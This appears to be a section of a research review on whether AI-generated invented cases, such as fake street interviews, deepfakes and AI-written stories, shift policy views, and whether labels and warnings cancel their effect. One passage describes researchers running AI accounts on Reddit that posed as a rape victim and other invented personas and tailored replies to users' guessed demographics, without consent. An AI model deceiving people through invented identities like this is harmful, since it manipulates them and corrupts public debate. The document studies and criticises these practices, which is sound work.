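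The match is probably misleading, because the correlation can also come from people assuming that others agree with them. Peter and Zerback interpret it this way, noting that students' own opinions correlated much more weakly (0.17) with their estimates of what elderly people thought. But the same pattern would appear if students followed their peers and ignored the elderly. Another problem is that participants in the Belgian experiment gave their own opinion before guessing the majority's, so those whose opinion had just changed may have adjusted their guess to match.

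Many participants were also willing to disagree with what they thought was the majority view. Two thirds preferred bike paths, while 60% thought that most Flemish people preferred highways. Perceived public opinion may have influenced their own preferences, but not enough to make the two match.

The expert interviews in the other Belgian experiment provide a more direct test, although the researchers did not design them as one. The expert presented a survey in which a large majority preferred either bike paths or highways, with no passers-by to illustrate the result. Viewers' own preferences moved towards the supposed majority, with a gap of 0.36 points after adjusting for earlier attitudes. This suggests that a belief about what other people want can change what a person wants. But viewers may have thought the expert was endorsing the majority's choice, and the experiment didn't check whether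 they believed the survey. A local politician's claim that most people in the community wanted bike paths had no detectable effect.

The effect of perceived prevalence on policy views is harder to measure. Suppose each person would support tougher benefit checks if they thought fraud exceeded some threshold, with these thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 50% of claims. An exemplar that raises everyone's estimate by 3 percentage points would change the minds of about 6% of people. If half the population decides on principle, regardless of the rate, the figure falls to 3%. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect a change that small reliably, far more than the classic experiments had. Those experiments could therefore have produced large changes in perceived prevalence along with changes in policy attitudes that were too small to detect.

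People who agree that a problem is common can want different things done about it. A viewer who now thinks benefit fraud is rampant might want lower benefits or more staff to check claims. Readers who overestimate how common deadly carjackings are could favour longer sentences, more police or better car locks.

Beliefs and preferences may also be related because people who already dislike a policy assume the worst about it. Someone may guess a high fraud rate because they oppose welfare, and lowering the guess would then do little to change their opposition. To test whether the belief affects the preference, researchers would have to change the belief without showing a case. They could tell a random half of the participants the true fraud rate, check that this group's estimates had moved towards it, and then ask everyone about benefit cuts. Neither the Belgian experiments nor Gooch's did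 this.

Some evidence suggests that cases can change attitudes without changing how common people think such cases are. If the story about the welfare recipient had worked only by persuading people that many recipients were like her, hearing that she was atypical should have cancelled its effect, and it didn't. People may have ignored the information, but they may also have reacted to the system allowing even one such case, which would require them to believe that the woman exists but not that fraud is common.

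## Do cases written by a machine work as well as real ones?

Much of the evidence on exemplars already comes from invented cases. The passers-by on Belgian television followed a script, and Gilliam made up Rhonda Germaine. Viewers had no reason to doubt that these people were real, so an invented welfare cheat can presumably provoke the same anger as a real one if viewers believe she is real.

A machine might invent duller people than a researcher or journalist would, or write in a way that readers recognize as AI, and either would make its cases less persuasive. The experiments closest to this question mostly use text. None of them measures support for a policy after people see a synthetic vox pop or an AI-generated video of an invented claimant.

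### Can a machine tell an absorbing story?

A story can persuade by immersing readers so deeply that they stop arguing with it. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) tested whether ChatGPT, using GPT-4, could write such stories. They gave it descriptions of stories from published research and compared its versions with the human-written ones in three experiments. The researchers wrote in Down To Earth that more than 2,000 people took part.

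ChatGPT's stories were about as immersive as the human ones in two of the three experiments and less immersive in the other. Readers argued less with ChatGPT's stories than with the human ones in two experiments and about as much in the other. The two kinds of story often had similar persuasive effects. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's fluency and logic make its stories believable. Another possible explanation is that a predictable story with few odd details gives readers less to dispute.

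According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu nevertheless thinks that AI is "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are". He and Liu attribute this to a lack of creativity and real-life experience. That may be a serious handicap in a story of several pages, but a 20-second complaint about immigration doesn't need much character development. GPT-4 is also old by now, so the results probably understate how well current AI can tell a story.

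### Persuasive messages with nobody in them

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) measured policy attitudes directly. In late 2022, the researchers had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write messages of about 200 words in favour of six policies. For two policies, ordinary people wrote competing messages, and in the smoking experiment the most persuasive writer won $100. Another group read an AI message that another person had picked as the most persuasive of five.

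In all, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. The table shows how much more each kind of message raised support than a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing.

| Policy | AI message (pp) | Lay person's message (pp) | AI message that a person picked (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
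| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four others, including a carbon tax | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The AI messages did about as well as those written by lay people. In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, the same share as among people who read a human one. Having people pick the best of five messages added about 0.9 points, a gain that could just about be due to chance. They had to guess which was best, whereas someone who runs a Facebook page can see which version gets the most clicks.

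These messages weren't exemplars, though. Readers rated the AI authors as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human ones, but 9 points less inclined to tell stories. Words like "I" and "my" made up 0.66% of the human messages and 0.01% of the AI ones. At the average message length, that is more than one such word per human message and about one in every 40 AI messages.

Since the AI and human messages worked equally well, personal touches don't seem to have been necessary. But the human messages differed from the AI ones in too many other ways to show how much those touches helped. Their writers may have made up for weaker arguments with better stories. Bai and colleagues also point to research suggesting that language models can easily use more pronouns, so the lack of people in the AI messages reflects how the models wrote then rather than a limit on what AI can do.

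### Stories about the reader's own life

The As-If Machine, which Ashkinaze and colleagues used to have people write about their own lives, uses much more personal detail. A participant first fills in a form about their circumstances. The system then writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects that person, and works out how the story might unfold. The participant continues it in their own words for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a continuation, which they can accept or ignore.

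In the science funding experiment, the participant phones a specialist about a health problem and learns that the earliest appointment is in 14 months. The hospital has lost a federal training grant and now trains fewer specialists. In the satellite experiment, a cyberattack disrupts everyday services such as card payments, phones and navigation.

The experiments had two comparison groups. One read a human-written text on the same subject. For science funding, this was a story about a girl cured of cancer by immunotherapy, and for satellites it was a NATO workshop scenario about the everyday consequences of an attack. The other group used the As-If Machine to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds that turn into colours. The table shows how much more participants supported the policy after writing about it than each comparison group did. "Less familiar" means people who rated their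 familiarity with the topic at 1 or 2 out of 7.

| Topic and participants | Compared with the human-written text (SD) | Compared with unrelated writing (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, everyone (1,007 people) | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Science funding, less familiar | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Science funding, more familiar | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Satellite security, everyone (894 people) | 0.54 | 0.67 |
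| Satellite security, less familiar | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Satellite security, more familiar | 0.47 | 0.53 |

People who knew less about a topic shifted their opinions more, as one would expect if they had fewer existing views to weigh against the story. But familiarity can't explain why opinions shifted more on satellites than on science funding. Participants rated their familiarity with both topics about equally, at just under 3 out of 7 on average, and people who knew more about satellites still shifted more than people who knew little about science funding.

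The researchers suggest this is because opinions on science funding were more settled. Over two years, American news outlets had mentioned science funding about 30 times as often as satellites, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in the comparison groups' attitudes to it, compared with 0.7% for satellites. This explanation is plausible, although 3.9% is very little for an issue on which opinions are supposed to be settled.

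The survey questions may also have mattered. One of the two science questions asked how much people like the participant had benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about a future funding cut gives little reason to change that answer. The effect on this question was 0.02 SD compared with unrelated writing, while the effect on the other, about the health research agency's ideal share of the federal budget, was 0.12 SD. The satellite questions mostly asked how important satellite security was and whether people would oppose cuts. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the science stories were closer in content to the survey questions than the satellite stories were.

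### What the human-written story did

The two comparisons also show how well the human-written texts worked. Co-writing beat unrelated writing by 0.10 SD and the story about the girl by 0.16 SD, so the girl's story did 0.06 SD worse than unrelated writing. The same subtraction for satellites shows that the NATO scenario did about 0.12 SD better than unrelated writing. The margin of error on each estimate is roughly 0.15 SD, so neither text had a detectable effect on attitudes.

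The girl's story was an ordinary exemplar, with one sympathetic patient and a happy ending, which researchers had designed to encourage support for science. Readers found it more emotionally affecting (4.6 out of 7) than the co-writers found their own stories (4.0). It also made science funding feel 0.44 SD closer to readers' own lives than unrelated writing did, but it didn't raise their support for that funding. The As-If Machine therefore did better than a story that hadn't worked, which isn't enough to show that AI writes better cases than people do.

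It is also unclear how much of the effect came from AI. The system offered 23,496 suggestions across the two experiments, and participants accepted 4,068 of them, about six each. The AI text mostly added physical detail and advanced the plot, while participants supplied the emotion and the first-person perspective. Participants who accepted more AI text were no more supportive of the policies afterwards. They may have persuaded themselves by working out how an attack would disrupt their own evening, which people watching a clip of an invented stranger don't have to do.

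### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested stories that people only had to read. They recruited American parents of children aged 15 or younger. Some parents read two letters written by GPT-4 in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. In one letter, the world had adopted strong climate policies and forests were recovering. In the other, it had not, and smog covered the city on most days. Other parents read similar letters from their own child as an adult, which included the child's name and home town. The child marries under a canopy of new trees in the happy future, but indoors in the bleak one because the air is unsafe and the forest has burned down.

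A third group read the same two futures as factual reports in bullet points. All three groups then rated a package of climate policies from 1 to 7. Compared with the reports, the stranger's letters lowered support by 0.01 points and the child's letters by 0.05, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. About 46% of those who read the reports did so, compared with 50% and 51% in the two letter groups, and these differences could easily be chance.

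Personalising the letters made no detectable difference to support or donations. Argyle et al. (2025) similarly found that AI messages customised to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The letters did increase parents' empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Parents who scored one point higher on empathy also scored about half a point higher on support for the policies. If empathy had caused that difference, the letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points. Either empathy doesn't increase support much, or something else in the letters offset that effect.

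Powdthavee and colleagues suggest one possible explanation. The letters made the good future seem less likely than the reports did, by 0.42 points with the stranger's letters and 0.30 with the child's. But given how strongly this belief was associated with support, the difference would have lowered support by only about 0.1 points.

Details may partly explain why the good future seemed less likely. Parents rated the child's letter as only slightly more realistic than not (4.55 out of 7). The As-If Machine had a similar problem with the 14-month wait, which was the second most common theme in participants' comments on what had worked and also in their comments on what hadn't. Someone who invents a case can choose every detail, but each detail is one more thing for people to doubt. Real cases have an advantage because an unlikely detail may be easy to check.

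### Why the results differ

The AI story about satellite security shifted people's opinions by two thirds of a standard deviation, while the one about climate policy didn't shift them at all. The science funding result was also close to zero compared with unrelated writing, so the satellite experiment is the exception. Americans have heard about climate policy for decades and about science funding for years, but most had probably never thought about satellite security.

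The satellite result may have come from active writing and new information together, with the writing making people apply an unfamiliar fact to their own lives. Writing alone can't explain it, since people who wrote about science funding barely changed their views. Many participants said they had discovered how much of their day depended on satellites, but new information can't fully explain the result either, since the NATO scenario also described everyday consequences and had little effect. An AI video can supply the unfamiliar fact but not the writing, so the NATO scenario's 0.12 SD is a better guide than 0.67 SD to what a synthetic exemplar might do on an obscure topic.

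The studies also differed in what they compared the stories with. Parents in the climate experiment's control group read about the same two futures as everyone else, so the experiment tested only whether a story adds anything to the facts. The reports and the letters may have raised support equally, but the experiment couldn't show this because every parent read one or the other.

The climate result also contradicts Bai and colleagues less than it appears to. One point on a seven-point scale is about 17 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. The data are compatible with the stranger's letter raising support by up to 3 pp more than the reports did, and the child's letter by up to 2.3 pp more, which is about the effect of a whole AI message in the earlier experiments. Support for the climate package was already high, at 5.8 out of 7, which left limited room for it to rise. That doesn't fully explain the letters'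 results, because support for higher income tax was only 4.1 among parents who read the reports, and the letters didn't clearly raise that either.

Exclusions are the main weakness of the climate experiment. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 who had opened both futures, as they had planned in advance. That left 659 parents with reports, 515 with the stranger's letters and 480 with the child's. If the groups started out equal, about 82% of the first group stayed in, compared with 64% and 59% of the others. People who will read two long letters about the climate probably care about it more than people who give up. This should have made the letters look more persuasive than they were, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain why the experiment found no effect, though they could have hidden one in some other way. The remaining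 groups had similar politics.

Both experiments also used scenarios that people knew were imaginary. The letter was supposedly from 2050, and the co-writers hadn't lived through a satellite attack. Viewers of a synthetic exemplar are meant to believe that the case is real, which may make it more persuasive.

### Invented lives on Reddit

In one experiment, people did believe the invented cases, because nobody told them they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of nearly four million members. Users post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind at least in part.

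According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts included ones posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These personas are exemplars because each uses an invented life as evidence about a social question.

The team described its method and first results in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, had another AI judge them in a knockout tournament and published the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which an AI had guessed from their earlier posts. A third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on replies that had won deltas.

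AI replies based on the post alone won a delta 17% of the time, personalised replies 18% and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. Careless human replies may explain part of that gap, but the AI replies based on the post alone also had a higher success rate than 96% of the community's experts, users who had each won at least 30 deltas.

These rates are very weak evidence about how well invented personal histories persuade people. The summary doesn't mention these histories, let alone compare replies with and without them. The AI may have won its deltas with good arguments alone. To find out, the researchers would have had to randomize which replies included a personal history.

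The success rates are also less certain than they appear. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped every post that the poster later deleted, which left 478. If people who stayed unconvinced deleted their posts more often, the rates are too high. If the groups were similar in size, the AI won only about 70 deltas in total. A delta is also a public courtesy that can mark a small concession. People who post in this community have asked for counterarguments, unlike someone who scrolls past a fake interview.

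Still, the experiment gives some idea of whether people notice AI-written comments. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 of them. The researchers said no user had suggested that an AI might have written them, even though members of the community look for flaws in what others write.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and objected that it broke the community's ban on AI comments, impersonated people and manipulated members without their consent. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm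 before posting it.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, but later announced that the results would stay unpublished. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The summary went offline, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy.

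### Faces and voices

Viewers of a vox pop respond first to a person who seems to be standing in the street, and text leaves that person out. *AI vs. Human Voices* came closer by testing voices. According to its 2024 abstract, the experiment compared a human and an AI voice that debunked myths about Covid vaccination. Listeners found the human more credible, and the human influenced their attitudes more, especially when the message was a story. The human's greater credibility didn't explain that extra advantage for stories.

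This counts against synthetic exemplars, since they depend on a machine telling a story aloud. However, a voice that listeners recognise as artificial works much like a label saying the story is synthetic, and people who make fake interviews try hard to avoid such a voice. The study also measured attitudes to a vaccine, not to a policy.

In *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, Ghosal (2026) studied content much closer to the fake migrants on social media. She used six kinds of prompt to make ChatGPT write stories about migrants, in English and Bengali, that were meant to provoke anger. She analysed the stories but did not measure their effect on readers.

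A direct test would not be hard to design. Three groups could watch the same 20-second complaint about benefit fraud, delivered by a real passer-by, an actor or an AI-generated person, while a control group watches something else. All four groups would then estimate how common fraud is and say whether they want tougher checks. Comparing the actor with the generated person would show whether the artificial face and voice matter, and adding a second script written by an AI would show whether the writing does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. Unlike the Reddit users, these participants could agree to take part and learn afterwards which clips were fake.

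## Does knowing that a case is invented cancel its effect?

Researchers who test fake clips normally tell participants afterwards which ones were fake, but this may not undo the effect. In most of the relevant experiments, a fake still influences people who know it is fake, though less than it influences people who don't.

On social media, people may learn that a case is invented from a label on the clip or from a fact-check days after watching, or they may suspect a fake without proof.

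### Labels on arguments

The best-known labelling experiment, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), tested arguments rather than cases. It showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had written the message, others that a policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. Everyone rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

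Support rose by 9.74 percentage points (pp) on average. It rose by 0.11 pp more with the AI label than with no label (95% interval: −1.73 to 1.96), so the label probably reduced the shift by no more than about 1.7 pp, less than a fifth of the total. Participants noticed the label, since 95% of those who saw it believed that AI was the author. Support rose by 1.04 pp less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among older people, that difference was 3.1 pp and statistically significant.

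Other research suggests that a label can make people more or less receptive to a message. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of AI in health communication, describes experiments in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that participants were more open to opposing political arguments when they thought AI had written them, because they saw AI as well informed, unbiased and uninterested in persuading anyone.

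Those advantages don't help an invented woman who says she sells her food stamps. Readers learn from the label that somebody made her up, probably for a reason. Her testimony is useful only if she exists, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad as it was before readers learned who wrote it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a councillor took a bribe, then hears from a witness whose testimony is nine times as likely if he took it as if he didn't. They should raise their estimate to 50%. If they then learn that the witness is computer-generated, they should go back to 10%, because her testimony is equally likely either way.

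Many exemplars combine personal testimony with an argument. If an invented claimant explains a real loophole in the benefit rules, the explanation is still correct after the clip is labelled. An invented passer-by who says that everyone is fed up with immigration offers only his own word as evidence, which the label undermines. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more than the logical messages they tested.

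### Warnings on fake footage

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a confession rather than an argument. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a minute of what looked like secretly filmed footage from a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. One version was a real recording of an actor, and another was a deepfake in which software had replaced the actor's face with someone else's. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

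Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", and others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. They all then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table shows the results of the second experiment, which had 275 participants. People counted as having "relied on the video" if they rated Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

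| Warning | Guilt rating, real video | Relied on real video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Relied on deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 90% | 2.14 | 86% |
| Generic | 1.49 | 82% | 0.73 | 63% |
| Specific | 1.29 | 66% | 0.62 | 47% |

In the control group, the average guilt rating was −0.29 and 10% relied on the video. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. The other two experiments gave similar results. In the first, 53% of viewers still relied on the deepfake after a specific warning. In the third, which used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, 56% did, compared with 88% without a warning.

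Keeping part of the effect may be reasonable. A viewer who thinks there is a one in three chance that the warning is wrong has some reason to keep about a third of the video's influence, and viewers in the second experiment kept 37%. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that even people who accepted the warning relied on the video, as 54% of them did in the first experiment. But those counted as accepting the warning seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake.

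A more serious problem is that John Carter doesn't exist. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty within a fictional story. This confusion is less likely with an exemplar about benefit fraud, because a question about how common fraud is refers to a real country. The effect that remains after a warning could therefore be smaller for exemplars than for Carter. The groups that watched the deepfake in the second experiment were also small (34 to 40 people each).

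The experiments that come closest to testing an invented witness are much larger. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments about a fictional hit-and-run, each with 1,250 British participants. Most participants watched an AI-generated woman say in a podcast interview that she had seen a local politician at the wheel. Some first read a warning that the video was a suspected deepfake and likely to be false. Warned viewers thought the politician was less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who never saw the interview did.

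In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation and the warning together removed only about half of the effect she had when introduced as a doctor without a warning.

The first experiment also varied her accent. British viewers found her slightly more believable with an Indian accent than with a British one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that flaws in an AI voice are harder to notice in an unfamiliar accent. If so, British viewers may be easier to fool with an invented migrant than with an invented British pensioner.

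### Why a correction leaves something behind

Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for false information that keeps affecting people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event. For example, if people learn that a witness who named a politician as the driver of a car was invented, they no longer know who drove it, and the politician is still the only answer they have been given.

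A fake benefit cheat leaves no such gap, because once viewers know that she was invented, there is no crime left to explain. Spearing and colleagues also note that corrections often eliminate the effect of false information on general impressions of a person. Both points suggest that a warning would work better on an invented claimant than on the hit-and-run witness. Ease of recall suggests the opposite, because a viewer who wonders how common fraud is may still think first of the woman in Atlanta, even after learning that she was invented.

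Warnings that a case is fake seem to work better than warnings that it is unusual. Every specific deepfake warning in the large British experiments reduced the video's influence. Neither the "atypical" label on the welfare recipient nor the disclaimer on the Belgian street interviews reduced the influence of those cases.

The wording of a label matters too. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images across two experiments. In the first, labels reduced belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 SD on average, but a plain "AI-generated" label reduced it by only 0.14 SD. In the second, the average reduction was 0.25 SD, and a label that also warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 SD.

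The plain label made almost no difference to whether people said they would share or like the post. This is a weakness because a labelled clip may spread about as far as an unlabelled one, and anyone can download it and repost it without the label.

These studies of footage and images measured beliefs about a person or an event, not support for a policy. The As-If Machine's imaginary satellite attack did change policy attitudes, which is some evidence that stories people know to be fictional can do so. But those participants wrote the story themselves, and the letters from 2050, which parents only read, did no better than a factual report.

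### Suspicion without proof

Most synthetic exemplars carry no clear warning, so viewers must rely on their own suspicions, which are often wrong. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to combine residents' comments about school boundaries into first-person stories. They then asked 198 American parents whether AI had written what they had just read.

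| What parents read | Suspected AI |
|---|---|
| Residents' own comments, lightly edited | 28.0% |
| AI stories, mostly opinions | 32.7% |
| AI stories, mostly experiences | 38.8% |
| AI stories, a mixture of both | 48.0% |

So more than a quarter of parents suspected AI when they read the words of real people. With about 50 parents in each group, the differences between the AI stories are too small to mean much. Video may be no easier to judge. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, an experiment with a high-quality deepfake, 32.9% of people who saw it without a warning noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who watched only authentic videos.

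If people can't tell which cases are fake, general distrust should weaken the effect of real cases as well. Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning reduced the effect of the real confession by 28%, measured against the control group, and the effect of the deepfake by 58%. Viewers who read the warning were not significantly more likely to think that either video was a deepfake. They seem to have become more cautious about Carter's guilt without deciding that the footage was false. The warning appears to have weakened the deepfake's effect more than the real video's, but the groups were too small to establish this.

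Suspicion that a case is invented could make a true story less persuasive. The account of Barbara Johnson, the pensioner who couldn't afford her medication, raised support for a policy by about 4 pp. By a rough calculation, the effect would have been 2.9 pp if 28% of readers had suspected that she was invented and ignored her completely. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because even a specific warning doesn't make most people ignore a video.

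The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main harm is bad actors dismissing real material as fake, not people falling for fakes. Researchers call the ability to dismiss real material this way the liar's dividend. For example, a minister who doesn't want to discuss a film of a real patient on a hospital floor can suggest that AI made it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested something similar by telling some viewers that the real confession was a deepfake. This reduced the confession's effect by about a third, so most of the effect remained.

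Public distrust of AI is high, but polls are a poor guide to how people react to a clip. *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, Verasight's May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, found that 44.7% would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites and advertisements. That might deter a candidate, but it won't deter an anonymous Facebook page that isn't running for office.

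Many voters also think that AI has already deceived them. In an October 2026 poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43% said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). An earlier version of the article, from the same day, gave 40%. The true share could be higher, because people who never found out they had been fooled couldn't report it, or lower, because others may have mistaken a real advertisement for a fake.

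### Finding out later

A fact-check usually appears after a clip has spread, when many viewers have already formed an impression. A correction at that stage may not remove the whole effect, as the experiments with a misleading AI-written article showed.

Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research in which people watched deepfakes that made real politicians look bad. Fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe the footage was real but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations, though the damage had largely faded by the end of the week. Viewers will keep seeing and judging those politicians. They have no need to form an opinion of an invented benefit cheat, but some of their anger at her could carry over to real claimants.

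People may also resent the deception. After the parents in the school boundary experiment gave their views, the researchers told those who had read AI stories how the stories were made. Many didn't mind, because the stories still seemed typical of what real parents think. Others were upset, and some felt scammed, especially if their stories had described personal experiences. This fits the idea that learning that AI was involved weakens personal testimony more than it weakens an argument. The researchers didn't ask about school boundaries again, so the experiment can't show whether finding out changed anyone's position.

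In the Philippines, Senator Ronald dela Rosa shared the fake interview with students about the impeachment of his ally Sara Duterte, and praised the students for understanding the situation better than adults. ABS-CBN's *AI fakes duel over Sara Duterte impeachment in Philippines* (2025) quotes his response when he learned that the interview was fake: "Even if it's AI... I agree with the point". He could say this because the students had made an argument he already accepted. Duterte's brother had a weaker position, because he had presented the clip as proof that young people didn't support the liberals, and invented students can't prove that. The page that made the clip said it had taken their opinions from real students, but even if this is true, nobody knows how many students it asked or which answers it left out.

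### What labels and watermarks reach

The European Union has the most ambitious disclosure rules. Labelling duties under its AI Act became binding on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work generally has to disclose that AI made or altered it. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that people could mistake for real, and that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".

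A realistic fake vox pop appears to need a label in the EU, even though the word "existing" in the definition seems to leave out an invented claimant, who resembles nobody in particular. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the person only had to look like someone who could exist, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Another firm, Reed Smith, notes that the final guidelines kept this broad approach and that the definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The guidelines are not binding, however, so a court could still interpret "existing" more narrowly.

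Written exemplars can avoid labels more easily. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a visible label only if it had no human review or editorial control. Under this rule, a campaign could publish a made-up letter from a struggling pensioner without a label, as long as an editor took responsibility for it.

On paper, the rules also extend well beyond Europe. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the guidelines treat content on the globally accessible internet as content used in the EU. That would include many posts by a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka, but regulators would have to identify who runs it and get them to comply.

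American rules are patchier. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* cites a count of 31 states with laws on deepfakes in political communications by April 2026. More than half of these laws apply only within a set number of days before an election. Such a law wouldn't cover a fake food stamp confession that goes viral during a budget dispute a year before the next election, though that may be when it matters most for policy.

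AI companies' safeguards have a similar gap. Some companies have promised to stop users from making deepfakes of real people, particularly candidates. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told the reporters on the Philippine story that fake street interviews are a "grey area" because they don't use the likeness of any living person. Nobody can complain that the clip used their face, and there is no genuine recording to compare it with.

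A watermark can flag a fake video no matter whose face appears in it, but viewers have to notice the mark. The fake student interview carried a barely visible one from Veo, Google's video generator. So did a rival clip in which an invented fish seller called for Duterte's trial. Both videos had millions of views. Bernard Senocip, who made the eight-second fish seller clip in about five minutes, added a "created by AI" tag on TikTok but not on Facebook.

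A label can reduce a clip's effect only on people who notice it. Suppose that viewers notice a label in 30% of views and that it removes 60% of the effect, roughly as the specific warning did in the experiment with John Carter. The clip would keep 82% of its total effect (1 − 0.3 × 0.6). If every viewer noticed the label, the clip would keep 40%. Even the 40% figure may be optimistic, because the large British experiments showed the warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video started, and a small tag under a clip gets much less attention. Labelling only some fakes may also make the others more believable. Spearing and colleagues describe earlier research in which labels on some misleading posts led people to assume that the unlabelled ones were accurate.

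## Does a large number of cases add up?

One fake interview probably does little to change which policies a viewer supports, but AI can make thousands of them. Thousands will have more effect than one only if they reach more people, if people who see several conclude that the problem is more common, or if many speakers making the same complaint look like a majority.

### Reaching more people

The best record of how AI changes a propagandist's output comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. They then used an OpenAI model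 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The published text sometimes included the model's notes, one of which described an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine".

With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the size of the team. To test whether the articles became less persuasive, they had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

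The operators got more articles without a detectable loss of persuasiveness. But the researchers tested the articles individually and didn't measure how many people had read them on the site, so they can't show that the extra volume changed more minds.

Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten news stories served mainly to make the site look genuine when it published one of its wholly invented stories. There were over a dozen of these. One, which was carefully made, claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

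A Facebook page with fake interviews can post many clips in the hope that at least one spreads widely. If each clip has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so, ten clips give the page a 5% chance of success, and 500 clips give it a 92% chance. This assumes that the platform treats each clip separately and doesn't penalise the page for clips that fail to spread.

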